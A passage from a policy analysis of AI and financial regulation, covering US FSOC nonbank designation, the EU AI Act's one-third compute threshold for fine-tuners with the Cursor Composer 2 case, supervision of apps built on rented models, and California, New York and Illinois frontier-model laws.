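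This case for entity rules depends more on how technology companies are organised than on any record of past failures. Borio and colleagues also worked at the same institution as Restoy and thank him for his advice, so their shared support for it is weaker evidence than support from separate groups would be.

Borio and colleagues also object to the idea that activity rules put competitors on an equal footing. If one company handles 60% of a country's payments and another handles 1%, an outage at the first would do far more damage, so a payments rule designed to protect the whole system should demand more of it. That is still an activity rule, but it puts the larger company at a disadvantage. Entity rules have the same effect when they require more capital from the largest banks. Neither approach guarantees equal footing, so regulators can't use fairness between competitors to choose between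 them. An activity rule for AI pension assistants could likewise demand more of one with ten million users than of one with a thousand.

### The American council that names firms

The United States has tried to bring risky nonbanks inside the regulatory perimeter one at a time. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), made up of the heads of the federal financial regulators and chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a nonbank for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the firm's distress, or its size or mix of activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the council has designated four firms, and all four had lost that designation by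 2018.

Since then, the council has changed its declared method repeatedly. Its latest proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would restore most of the 2019 approach:

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms or activities first? | Activities; a firm only if that doesn't deal with the risk | No fixed order | Activities first |
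| Must the benefits of designation justify the costs? | Yes | No such test | Yes |
| Does the council assess how likely the firm is to get into trouble? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat to stability? | Severe damage to the broader economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the broader economy |

The 2019 guidance gave two main reasons for starting with activities. Designating one firm can distort competition with rivals that do the same things, and existing regulators usually know more about the firms and products involved. In 2023 the council replied that it needed to be able to respond to a threat wherever it came from. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted that this put designation on an equal footing with the council's other powers. The 2023 position is closer to that of Borio and colleagues, who think the choice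 should depend on the risk rather than always begin with activities.

The cost-benefit test and the assessment of likely distress are meant to avoid burdening a firm that is unlikely to fail. But the council acknowledges that failures are hard to predict, and the 2026 proposal wouldn't require it to find that distress was reasonably likely. The proposal would also give the firm or its regulators a chance to fix the problem before designation, generally within 180 days. The campaign group Public Citizen and two others object in their *Comment to FSOC* that these steps would make it harder to designate firms that pose a real risk.

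A larger difficulty with starting from activities is that the council can't regulate them itself and can only recommend that another agency do so. The Congressional Research Service found that the council had used its formal power to make such recommendations just once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012. The 2026 proposal would let the council ask an agency in writing what it planned to do about a risk, but the agency would still be free to do very little. If no agency has authority over the activity, the council can ask Congress for a new law, but Congress hasn't acted on the requests it has received. The 2019 guidance kept designation available for such cases, though the council expected to use it only rarely.

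Staff presented possible revisions to the council in December 2025, and the council published the proposal in March 2026. It was still working towards a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September meeting, mentions no vote on the proposal.

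The votes suggest that these changes, each of which followed a change of administration, had more to do with who sat on the council than with new evidence about risk. The council voted unanimously to put activities first in 2019, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reported. It voted unanimously to drop that priority in 2023, according to Paul, Weiss' *FSOC Finalizes Guidance on Nonbank Systemically Important Financial Institution Designations* (2023), and was again unanimous when it later proposed to bring it back.

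The written method may also matter less than the council's willingness to use its power. The four firms had lost their designations before the 2019 guidance. The council made no new designations under the easier 2023 method, but it had little more than a year to use it before the administration changed. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, found that the council's designations committee didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were monitoring risks.

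Firms can escape designation by becoming less risky, which is partly what the power is for, so an empty list doesn't prove that the council neglected a dangerous firm. But a power that requires a separate decision about each firm does little to protect the public when officials don't want to use it. By contrast, large bank holding companies come under stricter Federal Reserve rules automatically, without a council vote. An automatic rule can still miss a dangerous firm that its drafters didn't foresee, which is the kind of firm designation was meant to catch.

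Designation has lasted much better for the systems that process payments and settle trades. The council has kept eight of them on a separate list since 2012. They face stricter standards from their main regulators, whereas a designated nonbank comes under Federal Reserve supervision in addition to any regulator it already has. This difference may be part of the reason the list of systems survived several changes of administration while the list of nonbanks is empty.

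## The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify another company's model

Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose AI model generally takes on duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The one-third figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, not from the AI Act itself. The Act puts duties on a model's provider, and its preamble recognises that a company can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes. The Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published the guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect.

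### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Commission considers that a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks the model can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, for example to public health or security. A company can't easily judge whether a change is significant, so the Commission offers the one-third figure as an "indicative criterion".

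A model trained with more than 10^23 operations usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it doesn't.

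The rule covers only training. A wrapper involves no training, so the company that makes it doesn't become the model's provider, though the Act's separate rules for AI systems may apply. Some fine-tuners may not become providers either, if they work through the developer's paid interface and never hold the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

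A fine-tuner that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its changes for the Commission's AI Office and for companies that build on the model. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law, a public summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative there. The documents need to cover only the modification. A company that trained a model on pension paperwork, for example, would have to describe that paperwork but not the original developer's training data.

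The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the modified model (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In an earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office explained that the fine-tuner would have to assess the whole modified model again. The final guidelines limit the ordinary duties to the modification, but not these heavier ones.

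Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when these discussions aren't enough.

The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they aren't law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could draw the line elsewhere. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines. In April 2026 the AI Office's published answers to common questions still gave the same one-third threshold and fallback figures, and the Commission repeated in them that its approach might change as the technology does.

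### Why a fraction?

The April 2025 draft used fixed compute thresholds. A fine-tuner would have taken on the ordinary duties at about 3.3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model. The Commission moved to a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If a fine-tuner trains the entire model, P is the same for the original training and for the modification, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. The rule then comes down to whether the fine-tuner used more than a third as much text as the original developer did.

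The pension fine-tuner is far below the one-third threshold. Training a model of 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens of paperwork takes about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. If training the original model took 3 × 10^24, the fine-tuner could use more than 5,000 times as much compute before it became a provider.

The one-third threshold treats models equally whatever their number of parameters, as the European Commission intended, but it takes less additional data to reach when the original model was trained on less. The guidelines' annex describes one unnamed model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another with 2.5 billion, trained on 12 trillion. A company that trained each of them on another 5 trillion tokens would become a provider of the second model, because 5 is more than a third of 12, but not of the first. Small models have often been trained on a lot of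 data for their size, so such differences could come up quite often.

The annex also settles some of the counting problems that made Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust compute thresholds. Companies don't have to count failed experiments. If a model may have systemic risk, they do have to count the compute used to generate private artificial training data, including data they later threw away. But a company that trains its model to imitate a stronger one doesn't have to count the compute used to train the stronger one. The annex allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a fine-tuner whose true figure is 40% of the original model's compute could report less than a third in good faith.

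### The arithmetic for three models

The table shows how the rule applies to a fairly small general-purpose model, a larger one below the systemic-risk threshold, and a frontier model. All figures are in operations.

| Training compute of the original | Limit for the fine-tuner (one third) | Limit if the original's compute is unknown | Limit in the April 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 |
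| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 |
| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 for ordinary duties, 3.3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk duties |

One of the annex's worked examples assumes that an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, runs at half its top speed, or about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a fine-tuner would reach the limit for the smallest of the three models after spending about $110,000, and the limit for the frontier model after spending about $37 million.

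The limit for the frontier model is also more than three times the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes a new model has systemic risk. A company that trained a model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission and test the model for systemic risks. If it instead used the same number of operations to modify a model trained with 10^26, it would not meet the one-third criterion, though the modified model would probably be more capable than the one trained from scratch.

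There is some justification for this, because the frontier model's developer has already had to assess its risks, whereas nobody has assessed a model that a company trains from scratch. The Commission reasons that the fine-tuner has to take over above one third because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. But this assumes that the developer can foresee the effect of a modification just below one third, and the guidelines give no evidence for that.

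The difference also makes regulatory arbitrage possible. A company that wants a powerful model without systemic-risk duties could start from a frontier model with published weights and keep its own training below the one-third threshold. This would be another case of Goodhart's boundary problem, but so far it is only a prediction based on the rule's incentives.

For all three models, a fine-tuner that doesn't know the original's compute and uses the fallback figures faces a much lower limit than one that does know it. For the middle model, the limit is 30 times lower. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause customers who fine-tune its model to become providers. Those customers have a good reason to estimate the compute, since almost any honest estimate will raise their limit.

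The final guidelines also seem to leave a gap that the draft would have closed. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and a fine-tuner adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the European Commission would have added the two figures together and made the fine-tuner responsible, because nobody had yet assessed the model's systemic risk. The final version still counts inherited compute towards a model's total, but its section on fine-tuners no longer has this separate test. The fine-tuner has used less than a third of the original's compute, so it doesn't meet the criterion, and neither company has systemic-risk duties. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still find that the change was significant, or designate the model by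 name.

It is also unclear how the rule would apply when several companies fine-tune a model in turn. If three companies each added 30% of the original model's training compute, they would together add 90%, but none of them would reach the one-third threshold.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion for the time being. One apparently did within eight months.

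In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references in it to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights Moonshot had published.

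Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes how Cursor trained it further. Cursor first used a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made many attempts at coding tasks and Cursor adjusted it towards the better ones. On Cursor's own benchmark, taken from its engineers' real work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's testing and 73.0 according to Moonshot.

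Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The figure is rough, and Cursor was under pressure at the time to show how much of the work was its own. If it is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third limit. Even if only an eighth of Cursor's compute counted under the guidelines, Composer 2 would still exceed the limit.

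Whether it would also cross the systemic-risk threshold is harder to tell. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and it is the smaller number that determines its training compute. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens. The formula then gives

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

On Robinson's split, Cursor would have added about 9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Act would therefore presume that Composer 2 had systemic risk, even though the model it came from did not.

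This result could easily change. The token figure may cover only the training of an earlier model, Kimi K2, in which case the true total is higher. But the total falls below 10^25 if more than about a fifth of Cursor's compute doesn't count. That is a real possibility because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts and only part of it to adjust the model. The annex doesn't mention such attempts by name, though they might count as synthetic training data. Robinson may also have been using a different definition of compute.

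Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is no longer a general-purpose model. The guidelines exempt a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if its compute is above 10^23. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. The Commission's draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be exempt, but the final version doesn't include that example. The argument also looks weaker for Composer 2 than for a model trained only on code, because Composer 2 began as a general model and can search the web, write plans and answer questions.

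If Cursor did become a provider and offered Composer 2 in the EU, it would have at least the ordinary duties for its own training. Those duties might not have prevented the surprise to its users, because the technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model. A software engineer using Cursor's tool would not normally see it.

Moonshot's licence addresses disclosure more directly. Digital Applied describes it as a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets companies alter and sell what they download. Moonshot's version adds that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. If Cursor was above either figure, it should have named Kimi from the start, unless it had separate terms with Moonshot. A private contract may therefore have required disclosure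 that the public rule didn't, although it was users who revealed that Cursor had used Kimi.

The clause may also affect Moonshot's own duties. The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from much of the documentation. Under the guidelines, a provider loses this exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users, but the licence may require users to credit the original developer. Moonshot's clause has elements of both conditions, and the guidelines don't settle which description fits it. If Moonshot is exempt, the Act doesn't require it to give companies like Cursor the documentation that other developers must supply.

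SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, later bought Cursor. By early December 2026 it had renamed the tool Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, 2026). The purchase doesn't change the calculation for Composer 2, because Moonshot is still a separate company, but the calculation could be different for a future model based on Grok. The Commission treats anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model, regardless of how much compute it uses. If SpaceX's companies counted as one provider, or if one trained the model on another's behalf, the group would be responsible for the whole model after even a tiny modification. The same training on another company's model would bring no new duties until it passed the one-third threshold.

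### Changes too small to count

Training compute may be a reasonable guide to how much a modification like Cursor's adds to a model's abilities, but it is a poor guide to risk, because a small modification can weaken a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues put the compute for such a modification at typically under 1% of that used in the original training, so a company that made one would use less than a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the one-third limit.

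In principle, the guidelines could cover such a company. The basic test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, and a change in systemic risk is enough. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the European Commission says it will always look at the individual case. But its *General FAQ* says companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute. A fine-tuner that relied on this answer would reasonably conclude that it had no duties.

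The AI Office may have thought the danger was remote. In the April 2025 draft, it assumed that no existing modification by another company significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It gave no evidence for this, and the final guidelines don't repeat it.

Experts working for the Commission's research centre start instead from how much a model's behaviour has changed (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*). One way to measure this is to test both versions and compare their abilities, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can show changes that an overall score would hide, because two versions might each get 70% of a test right but fail on different questions. The other way is to use a proxy such as compute or the amount of new data, which is faster and cheaper but still has to be checked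 against actual changes in behaviour.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, and they leave the choice of a cut-off to lawmakers and regulators. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. If they are right, the original developer can't reliably foresee the effect of either a small or a large modification, and the Commission's reason for drawing the line at one third looks weak.

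The Commission defends the rule mostly as a way to limit the burden on businesses. A spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all of the Act's obligations. The spokesperson didn't say how many businesses that is. Williams and colleagues' estimate of thousands covers everyone who modifies a model, so it can't show how many a lower limit would affect.

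Even the draft's much lower limit of 3.3 × 10^21 operations would have spared many small companies. A company could reach it for less than $4,000 at the chip price assumed above, but on a model of 30 billion parameters this would take about 18 billion tokens of training data, and the pension fine-tuner had only one billion. For the companies it did cover, the ordinary duties would have been fairly light, because they concern only the modification.

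The defence is stronger against a limit low enough to cover the removal of safeguards. Weakening or removing them can take as little compute as a harmless change, such as teaching a model about pensions, so no compute limit can separate the two. A limit that low would cover almost every fine-tuner, including those whose changes don't affect safety. Under the ordinary duties, these companies would produce many documents, but none would have to test whether the safeguards still worked. The systemic-risk duties do require testing, but few small companies could afford them.

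## Who supervises an app built on a rented model in the EU

The one-third rule doesn't affect a company that rents a model and leaves it unchanged. The AI Act still treats the company as a provider, but of an AI system, which is roughly the finished software people use, including the model. National authorities generally supervise such companies, though the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the same app if the model's developer sold it.

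### What the app's maker has to do

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells a wrapper on a rented model, an app that helps people write job applications. The start-up's duties depend mainly on what the app is for.

Under Article 50 (reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the start-up must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the app writes a cover letter, the start-up must also mark the text as AI-generated in a way software can detect. Correcting a user's spelling doesn't trigger the marking duty, because the rule exempts standard editing. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although apps already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output.

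Since 2 December the Act has also banned apps that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps designed to do this, as well as apps that can foreseeably be made to do it and lack adequate safeguards. A start-up that rents an image model therefore has to make sure its own product has such safeguards, whoever trained the model.

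The duties are much heavier if the app's purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes many uses in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Helping someone write an application probably isn't on the list, but ranking applicants for an employer is. If the start-up sold employers a version that ranked applicants, it would have to manage the risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test the tool's accuracy and security. It would also need a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before launch. A provider may conclude that its app isn't high-risk even though its purpose is on the list, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision, but it has to document that conclusion and register the app in an EU database.

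A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built. Article 25 describes three ways. The examples of the second and third come from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and companies.

- **Rebranding.** An employer puts its own name on a recruitment tool it bought. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
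- **Substantial modification.** A retailer buys a tool that passed its assessment for ranking outside applicants. Its staff then use the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. The original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, so the retailer probably becomes the provider.
- **Change of purpose.** A company takes a general-purpose chat system, which isn't high-risk, and builds a tool on it that filters CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change to the chat system.

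The third route is the hardest to apply, because a general-purpose system has no assessed purpose to compare the new use with. Schnurr describes a firm that gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff rank candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs. It is unclear whether this makes the firm a provider, and a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. An AI agent with access to a company's systems might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, whereas Article 25 presupposes that someone decided to change the purpose.

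When a supplier replaces the model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, the tool's accuracy may change a good deal. That change can count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not allow for it. A start-up may not control when its supplier retires the old version, so it has a reason to write a broad assessment at the outset.

None of this makes the start-up responsible for the model itself. The model's provider keeps the ordinary duties in Article 53, such as summarising the training data, and the heavier ones in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. The start-up could meet few of these duties anyway, since it has neither the weights nor the training data.

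### What the developer has to hand down

Article 53 requires the model's provider to give up-to-date documentation to companies that plan to use the model, such as the start-up. The documentation must be good enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from this requirement.

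Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk app and each of its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to extend these cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The law the EU adopted in July explicitly lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide, and allows fines for breaching the duty.

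But the start-up may have no contract with the developer. If it rents through a cloud reseller, or builds on another company's chat system, it may not even know every supplier. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) recommends passing information from one company to the next through existing contracts. A supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract with the high-risk app's provider concerning that app. It could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service, unless it knew about and had accepted such a use.

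The first part of this proposal is practical, because nobody can sign an agreement with a company they can't identify. The second part could leave app makers without information they need if developers put the exclusion in their standard terms. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported CERRE's project or gave input to it. Microsoft rents out models and would benefit from narrower duties. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

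The Act already contains a similar exclusion for complete AI systems. Under Article 25, if the provider of a chat system has clearly specified that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system, the provider doesn't have to help a company that does so by changing the system's purpose.

A developer can also exclude the EU market. If it has done so clearly, and a start-up still builds the model into an app for EU customers, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the start-up as the model's provider. The start-up then has the duties in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if the model has systemic risk. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen, so it would probably need to switch to another model.

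### Two identical apps with different supervisors

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act's rules on who supervises which app. It came into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has sole authority over an app built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if their providers belong to the same undertaking, roughly a group of companies under common control.

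National authorities supervise some apps even when the app and the model come from the same group. These are apps related to products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apps for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some apps that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The AI Office supervises any AI system that forms part of a designated very large online platform or search engine, even if the system runs on a rented model.

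Suppose the developer that rents its model to the Lisbon start-up launches an exact copy of the start-up's recruitment tool. Neither version is part of a large platform.

| | Start-up's tool, on a rented model | Developer's tool, on its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and high-risk duties | The same | The same |
| Supervisor of the tool's provider | National authority | AI Office |
| Supervisor of the underlying model | AI Office | AI Office |
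| Supervisor of an independent employer that uses the tool | National authority | National authority |
| First recipient of the provider's serious incident reports | Authority in the country where the incident happened | AI Office |
| Penalties | National rules, within the Act's limits | AI Office decision under the Act |

The AI Office has to forward incident reports promptly to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the developer's tool harms applicants in Portugal and its representative is in Ireland, the new clause requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Portuguese one.

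A Portuguese authority that suspected the developer of breaking the Act couldn't take enforcement action itself. It would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. If it did, it could inspect the developer's premises, demand access to the tool and accept binding commitments. It could also impose penalties of up to 5% of the developer's average daily turnover for each day the developer failed to comply with an order.

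If the developer bought the start-up, the AI Office would take over supervision of the start-up's tool, even if the tool's code stayed the same. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor could have the same effect on any version of Cursor's tool that runs on a Grok model. If a developer instead sold an app to an independent company and kept supplying the model, the app would normally return to national supervision.

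Some apps don't fit neatly into either category. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that a single product may send each question to whichever of several models is likely to answer it best. If a developer's app used its own model for some questions and a rival's for others, Article 75 wouldn't clearly settle who supervised it. A fine-tuner could also change supervisor without any sale. If it trained a model enough to become the model's provider and then built an app on that model, the same company would have developed both, and the app would presumably come under the AI Office.

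### When a model fails in several apps

Suppose twenty companies have built recruitment tools on the rented model, and a new version starts marking down applicants who took time off to care for children. An employer using the Lisbon start-up's tool notices the pattern, which may break discrimination law and so count as a serious incident under the Act.

The employer must immediately tell the start-up about the incident, and then the national authority. The start-up must report it to the authority within 15 days of learning about it, and must investigate. But the Act doesn't require the start-up to tell the model's developer. If the developer finds out and its model has systemic risk, it must report the incident to the AI Office. It has no specific duty to warn the other nineteen companies. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer has no specific duty to report the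 incident to anyone. Meyers and colleagues, who identified this gap, point out that this is true even when an incident involving the model has killed someone.

They suggest that lawmakers may have wanted to spare smaller model providers from monitoring their customers' apps, and to leave that work to whoever could best tell whether the model or the app was at fault. That would be reasonable if the app's maker could usually tell, but Schnurr notes that a company using a model through an API, the interface for sending it requests, typically can't see the logs kept at the model's end. The app's maker may therefore be unable to work out whether its own instructions or the model caused the fault. The model's developer could perhaps find out, but may never hear of the problem.

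The 2026 amendment slightly narrows the gap. When a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider's duty to help now explicitly includes information about known limitations and failure modes. A written agreement under Article 25 could also require each side to warn the other about incidents. But the amendment created no general duty to share incident reports along the chain, and these provisions apply only to high-risk systems. Meyers and colleagues find only one reporting duty for other apps built on a model without systemic risk. The app's provider must tell the authorities if it has reason to believe the app endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

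A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if it thinks the model's provider has broken the Act. This is of limited use to the other nineteen companies, because the developer doesn't necessarily break the Act by failing to warn them. They might argue that the developer's documentation was out of date, since Article 53 requires the documentation to cover the model's limitations. But they would first have to discover the fault, and the argument wouldn't work against the provider of an exempt open-source model.

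### What authorities can enforce now

Most of the duties in the recruitment example haven't taken effect. Authorities have been able to enforce much of the Act since 2 August 2026, including the disclosure duties in Article 50. But the amendment delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

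Article 25 is in the delayed part of the Act. Until December 2027, it doesn't require a recruitment tool's suppliers to agree in writing what help they will give, and authorities can't fine them for refusing. The rules that define a high-risk system are also delayed, so the duty to report serious incidents involving such systems probably has little practical effect yet.

A recruitment tool that is already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. That may be difficult for an app on a rented model, because the model's developer can replace it. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new version of the model counts as a significant change to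 the app's design.

### Is the split sensible?

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so it can examine a developer's model and app together. The exceptions leave some apps with national authorities that have specialist knowledge, such as financial supervisors. A Portuguese authority is also better placed than an office in Brussels to understand how Portuguese employers recruit, and it has to supervise most of those employers anyway. If the Lisbon start-up's tool fails because of poor instructions or an employer's misuse, a national authority can investigate without knowing much about how the model works.

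That depends on the authority having enough staff and expertise. In November 2025 Meyers and colleagues reported that many member states hadn't yet nominated their authorities. Eight months later, the amendment still gave late national preparations as a reason for delay. If some authorities remain weak, the same rules could be enforced very differently for identical apps. Banks made a similar complaint, that supervisors were stricter with them than with technology companies. The AI Office could also lack staff and expertise, because the amendment requires it to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

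A failure that starts in the model is harder for this system to handle. Twenty recruitment tools with the same fault could lead to separate investigations in several countries, and each authority might treat its case as a problem with one app. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the AI Office might spot the pattern if the reports include the model's name. But that duty applies to high-risk systems, and a model's first failures could easily appear in apps outside that category.

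Supervision is split according to who owns the app and the model, which is a poor guide to where a failure will start. Moving every app to the AI Office would deal with shared faults but give it far more companies to supervise. Requiring developers and app makers to warn each other about serious incidents would probably be cheaper, and would help the other nineteen companies sooner than an investigation could. But this requirement wouldn't help users in a country whose authority lacks the staff to act on a report.

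## California, New York and Illinois: laws for the largest developers

Three American states have passed safety laws that cover only the developers of the largest models, whereas the EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make models and on companies that make apps. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

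All three laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws therefore don't cover a pension assistant that gives thousands of people bad advice, whoever makes it.

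### A compute test and a revenue test

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, has almost the same definitions as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is roughly anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

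Few companies meet the compute test. ARI noted in August 2026 that only the largest training runs reached 10^26 operations. By the rough estimate given earlier, training Cursor's Composer 2 took about an eighth of that, too little to make Cursor a frontier developer in any of the three states.

These laws combine a model-based trigger, the compute test, with an entity-based trigger, the revenue test. The compute test determines whether the laws cover a company, and the revenue test determines how much a covered company has to do. A bank or supermarket chain that has never trained a model therefore has no duties under these laws, however large it is.

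Some duties concern the whole company, such as its internal governance, but most apply only to its frontier models. If OpenAI released another small but capable model like o1-mini, it wouldn't have to publish a safety report on that model, even though its other models would make it a large frontier developer. California and Illinois encourage but don't require developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models. A purely entity-based law of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan favour could cover such a model because of who made it.

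### What covered companies have to do

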